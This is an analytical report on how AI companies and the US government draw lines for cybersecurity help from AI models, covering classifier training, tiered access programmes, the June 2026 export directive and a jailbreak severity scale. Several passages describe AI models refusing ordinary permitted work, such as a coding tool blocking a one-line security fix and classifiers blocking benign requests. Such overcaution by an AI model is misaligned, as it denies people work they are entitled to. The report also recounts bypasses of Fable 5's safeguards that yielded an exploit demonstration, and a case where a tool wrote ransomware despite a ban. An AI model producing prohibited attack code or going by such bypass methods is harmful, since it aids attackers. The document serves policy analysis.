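| Simple filter | 37.4% | 64% |
| SSD, an unlearning method | 35.0% | 52% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 28.2% | 45% |

The filter came close to SSD on the cyber questions and did much less damage to ordinary knowledge. But it fell well short of RMU, and it lowered the cyber score only about a third of the way to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

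The small model had not seen the WMDP training material, and its instructions did not mention hackers or harm. Thaker and colleagues explain that it separated expert questions from non-expert ones. WMDP's questions were expert-level, while the ordinary questions came from a general academic test with college subjects. A filter that recognises difficulty can therefore do fairly well on the benchmark without recognising danger.

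In real use, such a filter would probably block a specialist's hard question about patching and allow an easy question about breaking into a neighbour's account. A benchmark that doesn't separate difficulty from danger will still give the filter a good score, so a better one would include hard defensive questions and easy offensive ones. The experiment also relied on the assumption that users would not try to trick the filter, which is optimistic for a cyber safeguard.

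### Who checks the model's idea of danger?

If one model writes the examples and another grades the results, both may make the same mistakes. This circularity objection applies to part of the constitutional classifiers work. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model's answers to create a marking scheme for each weapons question. A model then graded the answers that testers had extracted. If the models were wrong about which details matter to a weapon maker, the grades would not reveal it.

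The grading did turn out to be a weak point. The most successful testers mainly reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or got very long answers that scored well because of their length. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grading did not reliably distinguish "benign knowledge" from information someone could act on, which is much the same distinction the classifiers were supposed to learn.

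The process was not entirely circular, however, because people chose the questions and invented attacks, and the researchers measured refusals on real conversations. Developers working on cyber can also check a model's judgments by running code. A model may label a file a reliable exploit, but a test on an isolated machine can show that it only crashes the program. Such tests remove one source of error, though they don't settle whether a provider should have released the code.

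A classifier can also learn superficial cues from the model that wrote its examples. The model might, for instance, make every attacker rude and every defender polite. The cross-domain study tried to prevent this by inventing users who could plausibly belong on either side. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that a model asked simply for "unsafe" examples tends to reflect its own safety training instead of the policy it is meant to illustrate. These examples are often harmless, and training on them leads to over-refusal.

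But the same study told its model to "avoid grey areas" when inventing situations. That makes the labels more reliable, because nobody has to decide the difficult cases. It also leaves the classifier with few examples of disputed requests, which are the ones that need a definition.

### The same words, a different line

The boundary set by a written policy depends partly on the model that applies it. In another of their experiments, Thaker and colleagues gave two models the same clear instruction to check whether answers contained information about any of the fictional authors on a list. With ten authors on the list, GPT-4 caught 97.5% of the forbidden answers and left 99.6% of the permitted ones intact. The much weaker LLaMA-2-7b caught 99.5% of the forbidden answers but left only 9.9% of the permitted ones intact.

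Stronger models may agree more often, but cyber seems to be a difficult case. Zhu and colleagues had two larger models judge which of two passages was more relevant to a subject. The models generally chose the textbook over the other sets. The only exceptions were in cybersecurity, where one model chose the experts' set and the list of key facts over the textbook. A developer who replaces the labelling model could therefore move the boundary without changing the policy, and might not notice unless somebody compared the old and new decisions.

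People also move the line deliberately. Anthropic decided to let all users of its Fable 5.1 model look for vulnerabilities in source code. A policy can cover more or less over time even if its wording and the model stay the same. Anthropic has a rule against finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, so the rule covers less as those models get better.

When a model proposes the categories, there may be no approved policy to compare them with. A person could read Zhu and colleagues' ten subdomains in a minute and their 800 bullet points in an afternoon. That would be an easy safeguard, but their method aims for almost no human effort. Xu and colleagues measure relevance partly by how close a text is to the subject's keyword, which again checks whether the text is about cybersecurity, not whether it is dangerous.

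### Why developers use models anyway

The best argument for letting a model write the definition is speed. When biologists' harmless questions kept triggering the safeguards on Fable 5, people at Anthropic rewrote the constitution with advice from internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. This took several weeks and reduced biology-related interruptions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In June, Anthropic retrained a cyber classifier in about two weeks after a reported bypass, although the new version flagged more routine coding. By comparison, Wassenaar's members took four years to fix their wording on intrusion software.

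Models can also express one forbidden request in more languages and disguises than a team of experts can. Sharma and colleagues found that more training data and more kinds of disguise generally made their classifiers more robust. This helps against people who try to hide a request, but if the original example had the wrong label, the model will repeat the mistake in every version.

Consistency is a more limited advantage. Many human evaluators of software flaws changed their evaluations nine months later. A fixed model doesn't get tired or change its answers over time in that way. But it can be consistently wrong, and the advantage lasts only until the developer replaces the model.

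Outsiders can also examine a written policy if the provider publishes it. A penetration tester, for example, can point to the sentence that blocks legitimate work and ask for a change. But the policy describes only the intended boundary, and the provider may choose to block more. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including many it considered harmless, to be sure of catching the dangerous ones. An auditor therefore needs the policy, the blocking threshold and a sample of decisions, preferably borderline ones.

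### A short policy for the invented flaw

The cross-domain study's policy allows level 1 of the invented flaw because explaining memory errors is educational. It doesn't settle whether the other three levels are allowed, because it makes the answer depend on the user's intent, which the model usually can't check.

A policy about content would be easier to apply, but its authors would have to be more specific:

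| Where the line goes | What the authors must specify | A close pair of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Between levels 1 and 2 | Whether naming a product or version is enough to block an answer, and whether this changes once a fix is public | The same explanation with and without the name of the faulty function |
| Between levels 2 and 3 | Whether anything that triggers the flaw counts, even if it only crashes the program | A description of the faulty function, and a test that crashes it |
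| Between levels 3 and 4 | Whether "dependable exploit" means running outside instructions, defeating protections, working on most machines or including delivery | A test that only crashes the program, and one that also runs a command |

Suppose the people writing the definition choose the line between levels 3 and 4. They might allow code that only crashes a test copy of the library, and block code that runs commands or helps deliver an attack. That rule would fit in two sentences, but it would not settle the familiar hard cases: flaws whose simplest demonstration runs a command, crashes that are themselves harmful (such as one on a hospital's server), and attacks split into small requests.

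If the people writing the definition don't settle these cases, the model will settle them when it writes the examples. It might treat every crash test as safe, or every mention of a hospital as an attack, and repeat that choice thousands of times. The people who approved the two sentences would never have considered that choice. They could find many such choices by asking the model for its hardest examples and having security experts label those by hand before it writes the other 50,000.

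## Where do AI companies draw the line, and for whom?

A penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words, so a company can't distinguish them by the content of the request. Anthropic and OpenAI now use tiered access, placing fewer restrictions on verified users than on anonymous ones. Each company therefore has several boundaries. The one for the general public depends mostly on what the request contains, while those for verified users depend more on who they are and what they have permission to test.

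### From two categories to four

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked requests into two categories. Prohibited uses were activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, also have legitimate defensive purposes. Security professionals could apply to the company's Cyber Verification Program to have the dual-use blocks lifted, but not the blocks on prohibited uses.

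For Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, Anthropic published a finer division:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus programs | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
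| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The longer list also changed what "prohibited" means. Anthropic acknowledged that defenders regularly do some of the things in the top row, including evading antivirus programs. It prohibited them anyway because they help attackers far more than defenders and often appear in real attacks. This test differs from "almost always malicious" and is closer to how Linder and colleagues weigh an answer's danger against its value to defenders.

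### The safety margin

Anthropic designs its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including some that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin makes the classifiers less likely to miss a harmful request. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the classifiers may only unlock something harmless. Anthropic says this happened with the bypass that led to the US export directive in June.

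As a result, users get more false alarms, which Anthropic knew they would find frustrating. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the request goes to the older, less capable Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer.

### Source code and binaries

Anthropic changed which cyber tasks the public can use its models for when it released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, anyone can use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. Its classifiers block penetration testing, exploit generation and searches for vulnerabilities in binaries, the compiled files that computers run.

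Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains why the company treats searching for bugs in binaries differently from searching for them in source code. Searching source code is a normal part of writing secure software, while attackers often have no source code and must search the binary. Anthropic blocks binary searches for everyone, though it accepts that some people have innocent reasons for them.

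The company expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. In the company's samples of real traffic, Opus 5 blocked far fewer searches of source code and slightly fewer searches of binaries than Fable 5, and its classifiers flagged nearly as many harmful requests. But an AI model graded the samples, so the comparison has some of the circularity that affects other model-written boundaries. Part of the expected 85% reduction also comes from permitting a whole activity rather than from more accurate classifiers.

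Anthropic's tests of the models without safeguards help explain why it separated finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. In a test on open-source software, Opus 5 made at least some progress on 79.4% of targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5's underlying model with fewer safeguards. But Opus 5 produced complete exploits for only four targets, while Mythos 5 produced them for 13. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Opus 5's rate is still high enough that the public version depends heavily on its classifiers.

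The line between source code and binaries separates defenders from attackers best for private software, where the owner has the source and outsiders usually don't. It works poorly for open-source software such as PHP or the invented library, because anyone can read the code, and an attacker can ask Opus 5 to search it as easily as a maintainer can. It also works poorly for a hospital that wants to check a device it bought, since the hospital may have only the binary.

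OpenAI had already treated analyzing binaries as something defenders need. In April it released a model that lets security professionals look for malware and vulnerabilities in compiled software without the source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. But OpenAI gave the model only to vetted users, so the two companies disagreed less about public access than the release suggests.

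### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October, everyone in Anthropic's programme had the same level of access. On 6 October 2026, the company introduced three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out in detail:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, imitating real attackers | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
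| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer | None |

Defense Access requires fairly little proof. Individuals show a passport or other official photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their work. Organisations also provide registration details and attest that they have basic account security. The security requirements become stricter from 15 December.

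Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant does this work. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, work agreement or client reference. A company with its own red team must show an established security programme, name the team's leader and provide evidence of the team's skill. All applicants also attest to controls such as background checks and company-owned devices.

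Most of this shows that the testers are genuine, but it is weaker evidence that they have permission for a particular test. In-house and government teams confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, but Anthropic does not describe checking each approval itself. The company is in much the same position as an exporter using the American ACE exception, who knows more about the customer than about what the customer will do later.

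Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight operations and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they have permission to test such systems and explain what work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application "in depth in collaboration with the US government", but its programme page doesn't name the agencies or explain whether they can veto an applicant. The government's involvement makes sense for American infrastructure, since officials may know who has authority to test it. A European grid operator might be less comfortable with the US government helping to review its application.

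### Giving users the results without the model

Approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A firm that uses Claude for clients needs separate approval for each service it offers, and its staff must review whatever the client receives. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the less restricted model themselves.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users have direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards something harmful, and much lower when they receive only a specific output, such as a patch. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. It returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but customers can't use it to ask Mythos 5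 for an exploit.

This boundary seems more dependable than a classifier that must infer the purpose of an ambiguous request. But it doesn't remove the dual-use problem, because a precise list of flaws in a widely used library is level 2 knowledge and would also help an attacker.

### What stays banned for everyone

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request in which the user states malicious intent. These are examples, and the company's general usage policy still applies.

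The October list mostly names results and purposes, whereas the one for Fable 5 named techniques, such as evading antivirus programs and setting up hidden channels to control a compromised machine. Red teams need such techniques to imitate a real intruder. The change is sensible once the company knows who the user is, but it also means trusting the user more.

At least one early ban was easy to break. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding tool blocked legitimate security research in April by refusing to identify patterns in some new configuration options. A few days later, the researcher joined the verification programme and was warned that ransomware, the standard example of a prohibited use, was still forbidden, but the tool then wrote ransomware anyway.

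Anthropic has since changed its models and classifiers. Before Opus 5's release, one outside company spent about 100 hours attacking the safeguards and completed one of the harmful sample tasks. Two others completed none, according to Anthropic. These results are encouraging, but they seem to concern the safeguards for ordinary users, whereas Helton asked whether the bans hold once a user has approval.

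Helton compares the programme to the "know your customer" rules, under which banks verify a customer's identity, learn what their normal activity looks like and examine riskier customers more closely. The October tiers make the programme more like these rules, since the people who want the most dangerous help now have to provide the most evidence.

### How OpenAI's rules differ

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. The programme initially looked more open than Anthropic's approach. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5, to only about 40 organisations.

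OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Trusted Access. It has a standard level for everyone and two tiers that require approval, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table compares them with Anthropic's rules:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Without verification | Opus 5 finds flaws in source code | Models help with secure code review, patching and general defence |
| Individuals | Defense Access, which includes the Mythos models | Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models but not the newest |
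| Organisations that do offensive testing | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red, with separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |
| Working on other people's systems | Separate approval for each service offered to clients | Only with explicit permission, and customers may not use the access themselves |

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly swapped positions since April. A verified individual can now use a less restricted Mythos model from Anthropic, while Daybreak Blue leaves OpenAI's standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who wants fewer refusals on that model needs Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. But this compares only the written rules. OpenAI's standard safeguards might allow some requests that Anthropic's safeguards block, and only running the same requests through both would show which company is stricter in practice.

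OpenAI also relies more openly on permission. Its policy prohibits helping to compromise a computer system, including through dual-use work that is malicious, unauthorised or beyond what the system's owner allowed. A classifier can rarely confirm from a request that the owner gave permission, so OpenAI needs the checks on applicants as much as Anthropic does.

After approval, OpenAI's users still need an administrator to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and in the Codex coding app each user must then switch it on. This keeps the looser rules away from work that doesn't need them.

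Google, Amazon and Microsoft are working with Anthropic on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would help companies discuss how badly a boundary has failed, but it wouldn't settle where the boundary should go.

### One million requests

Even an accurate classifier can block mostly innocent people, because attackers send so few of the requests. Suppose that a company receives one million security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such system:

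- Malicious requests blocked: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- Legitimate requests blocked: 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950
- All requests blocked: 990 + 49,950 = 50,940

Of the 50,940 requests the company blocks, 990 (about 2%) are malicious, so it blocks roughly 50 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

Catching every malicious request would barely change the share of flagged requests that are malicious. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to about 17% and spare almost 45,000 legitimate requests.

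If the company widens its safety margin, doubling its false alarms to 10% to catch 99.5% of malicious requests, it stops five more malicious requests and blocks another 49,950 legitimate ones. This might be worthwhile if one of the five would have led to an attack that shut down a hospital, but it clearly isn't if all five users could get the same answer from an open-weight model.

The same arithmetic supports tiered access. Suppose a group of verified testers sends 100,000 requests and only one is malicious. The original classifier would block about 5,000 legitimate requests to try to stop that one, so it makes sense to loosen the rules for this group and rely more on checking logs afterwards. The case for this is weaker if the company verifies people carelessly or an attacker steals a verified account, which is presumably why both companies also set security requirements for some of their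 tiers.

However, the calculation counts requests rather than prevented attacks. One attacker may have sent most of the 990 blocked requests, and can rephrase the question or switch to another model.

### The cost to defenders

Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, a Russian news report that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, collects complaints that researchers made in July. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, said it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, because an attacker might be unable to reach the flaw, or it might matter only in a rare configuration. Researchers also complained that, even after verification, the same request could produce a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

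Some security specialists have moved to open-weight models. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions on commercial models push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as GLM. Hugging Face's staff used a GLM model when commercial models refused to help. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes security vendors making similar changes to their products.

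Besides refusals, secrecy can drive researchers away from the big cloud models. Crowdfense trades in zero-day exploits, so its idea of legitimate work is broader than many defenders'. Paolo Stagno, its chief technology officer, said his colleagues use cloud models mainly for reverse engineering. They prefer to find bugs and write exploits on local systems, because an unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars and they don't want the details to leave the company. Looser classifiers wouldn't solve that problem. Other researchers told reporters the filters didn't bother them much, since they use AI only for preparatory work.

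The companies replied that they address this problem through verification. Anthropic said its programme lets it block ransomware and mass data theft without cutting researchers off from dual-use work. OpenAI said that access depends on a user's identity, organisation, type of work and account security, and that approved users face fewer blocks, though some filters remain.

Anthropic's October tiers address part of the July criticism. An established testing firm can now apply for permission to develop exploits, which Anley's argument supports. But an independent researcher, however skilled, can't get Red Team Access and normally can't get Daybreak Red either. This is a serious gap because many people who find bugs for rewards work alone.

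The public line still causes trouble too. In November, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to the author's own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it from making the fix. Under Anthropic's own categories, this sounds like benign use. The author, a senior engineer, also objected to showing a passport, waiting days for a decision and giving up exemptions from data retention. (The last complaint is only partly right, as organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for their internal work.)

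These accounts show what kinds of problems occur, but not how often, because people who get a useful answer rarely post about it. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, which uses that name for the harm done by blocking legitimate security work, recommends that organisations record how often models refuse their requests. Such records would be much better evidence than anecdotes, especially if several companies pooled them.

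### The invented flaw, tier by tier

The table shows how each company would most likely treat a user's question about the memory-safety flaw in the invented library, assuming the library is open source. Neither company publishes rulings this specific, so the results are based on their published categories.

| Request | Anyone using Opus 5 | Anthropic's verified users | OpenAI's users |
|---|---|---|---|
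| Level 1: how this class of flaw arises | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Level 2: which function in which version | Allowed if the model searches the source code, blocked if it searches a binary | Allowed from source code | Probably allowed for everyone, as code review |
| Level 3: a proof of concept that crashes the program | Probably blocked as exploit generation | Defense Access, to check that the flaw is real | Daybreak Blue, or Red on the newest models |
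| Level 4: a dependable exploit with delivery | Blocked | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red |

Level 3 is again the hardest to place. A programmer debugging the library may need a test that makes it crash, and Anthropic treats debugging as benign. The classifier has to distinguish such a test, written for ordinary programming, from the start of an exploit.

The tiers don't always become stricter as the levels rise. If a verified red team ran the level 3 code against a live public server, the crash could count as a denial-of-service attack, which Anthropic prohibits in every tier. The same team could get help with a level 4 exploit that breaks into the server without crashing it. If the server controls part of a power grid, the team would probably need Specialized Access, so the US government would help review its application.

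## What happened when the United States put export controls on two AI models?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until July. Officials believed that someone had got dangerous help from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market gave the same help. So the dispute was partly about whether to judge a model by what it can do or by what it adds to the tools attackers already have.

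### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the news reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

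The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that night.

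On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let listed American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. That order would make sense if the department cared mostly about who was using the model, rather than about dangers in the model itself.

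Lutnick dropped the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### A private letter instead of a public list

Bloomberg published the directive on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. This letter covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

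The June letter named two products from one company, whereas a published control list, such as Wassenaar's, describes a kind of item and applies to everyone who exports it. The Bureau could send the letter without publishing a draft and inviting comments, the step that had let security researchers defeat its intrusion-software proposal in 2015. The Biden administration had tried to put AI model weights on the American list, but the Bureau rescinded that rule in May 2025, so the list had no current entry to apply to Anthropic.

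The letter cited two legal provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review finds this a strange choice for an order that also covered the British and the Japanese, and notes that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

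### Is using a model an export?

To reach foreigners inside the United States, the Bureau relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's country of most recent citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled designs to an engineer from India in San Francisco counts as an export to India.

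A person who types a question into Fable 5 sees only its answer, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review doubts that this counts as a "release". Under the Bureau's 2016 rule, potential access to a technology isn't enough to count as one, and the Bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can train a rival model on Fable 5's answers, and so extract the technology gradually. But people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program with enough effort, and the rules still exclude compiled programs from deemed exports.

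*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority "plausible". The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that helps a foreigner build one might therefore itself be controlled technology. This theory would put the boundary around dangerous answers, which is much closer to the government's concern. But the letter required a licence for the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the controls already covered it.

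The objections seem stronger to the extent that the order covered ordinary users. Access to the model weights is different because the weights are the technology itself. A control limited to the weights would have affected only some of Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including people needed to fix the safeguards.

The Commerce Department never withdrew its argument about deemed exports. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes the department's final letter, which ended the licence requirement for exports "including deemed export". The department could therefore make the same argument about another model.

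### A line between nationalities

The directive did not distinguish between the four levels of the invented flaw. It barred foreign nationals from asking Fable 5 for anything, whether a reliable exploit, a textbook account of memory errors or a recipe. The directive itself did not stop an American criminal from asking for any of these.

Anthropic couldn't have enforced this line well even if it had tried. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that users don't register their nationality and can easily disguise their location, and that an American could forward the answers to a foreigner. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software had a similar problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, warns that a deemed export could occur when a foreign employee uses an internal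 tool that automatically sends requests to the model.

Peter Swire, who modelled when secrecy helps security, thinks the government wanted this result. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, that officials used export controls as a legal tool but that "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". If he is right, officials restricted use by nationality only because that was what the available law allowed.

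### How dangerous was the finding?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI whom Rozenshtein quotes, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the company refused, and the government reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort.

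Anthropic's first statement described a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It didn't mention the code demonstrating an exploit, which the company acknowledged on 30 June. On the scale used for the invented flaw, the first statement described level 2 and the later account added something at level 3 or a little above, while a "cyber weapon" sounds like level 4.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

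This is good evidence that the specific answers in Amazon's report were not very dangerous. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in the result, and its post doesn't explain how much help the weaker models received, which matters because a flaw is easier to find again once someone has picked out the right code. The tests also can't show what else the bypass might have produced for a more determined user. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK AI Security Institute had found another way past Fable 5's safeguards within hours, at least for single exchanges, and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. An official who received Amazon's report that week had some reason to fear that worse would follow.

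Anthropic had also encouraged that fear by describing the first Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. It then began selling the same class of model with safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

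The weakest part of the government's case is that the controls didn't cover other models. If Fable 5's answers were dangerous, so were the same answers from GPT-5.5, which users could get without a bypass. Some observers concluded that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply chain risk". It is also possible that officials didn't know, on the Friday evening, what the other models could do. Either way, the letter contained no standard another company could have used to check its own model.

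### The security professionals' letter

On Sunday 14 June, 54 security professionals published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organised the letter, and SC Media later reported more than 100 signatories. Poireault (2026) summarises their case in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. The signatories accepted that the models were "quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits", but argued that other models had equivalent abilities and that any good coding assistant must be able to recognise insecure code. They asked the government to lift the controls and to handle future cases through an "open, scientific and transparent process".

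Many of the signatories use or sell security tools, so they had something to lose. But their concern about defenders had some basis. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in a single version of Firefox.

Several critics compared the directive to the American controls on encryption in the 1990s. Fortune (2026) reports that in 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, with a notice on the back classifying the shirt as a munition, and urged people to wear it across the border. The comparison works for knowledge such as that code, which anyone could copy and the government could not have recalled. It works less well for Fable 5, because the model's weights never left the servers that run it, and the government was able to end access worldwide in an evening.

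### What Anthropic changed

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a stricter safety classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, part of the department disagreed, then or later, with the reason for the department's own directive.

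The stricter classifier probably did little to reduce the danger. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. An attacker therefore loses very little, while a programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier gets a weaker model. The change makes sense as reassurance, or as a precaution against variants of the technique that might have produced something worse.

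Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. It opened a programme for outside researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

### A scale for safeguard failures

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed way to describe how bad a bypass was. In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of the scale it was developing with other companies, which it called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. CNAS had proposed a similar set of measures on 26 June:

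| Anthropic's measure | Low score | High score | Nearest measure from CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Unlocks: how dangerous the output is, and whether people could already get it |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works almost at once | None |
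| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public | Diffusion |

CNAS adds a measure of depth, which is whether the bypass works for one exchange, a conversation or a long autonomous task.

On Anthropic's scale, assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for instance if the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. Capability gain matters more than the other measures because a score of zero on it ends the assessment. A bypass that is public, takes no effort and works on everything still rates CJS-0 if it gives attackers nothing new.

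If Anthropic's tests were right, the finding that took two models offline would score at or near zero on the company's scale. Anthropic was not a neutral author, since the first thing the scale measures is the basis of its best defence in June. But CNAS reached much the same idea independently. It wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported bypass and try it on models from across the industry. The agencies would then be making the same comparison as Anthropic, without relying on the company under suspicion.

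The scale has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, but it is still a proposal. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the proposed system covers a jailbreak's capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It resembles CVSS, the system for rating software vulnerabilities, and assessors may apply it just as inconsistently.

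### Measuring the gain over available tools

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the Log4j library. If a bypass had led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. If the same bypass led a model to find it today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects it. The model's output is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on output would give the wrong answer in one of them.

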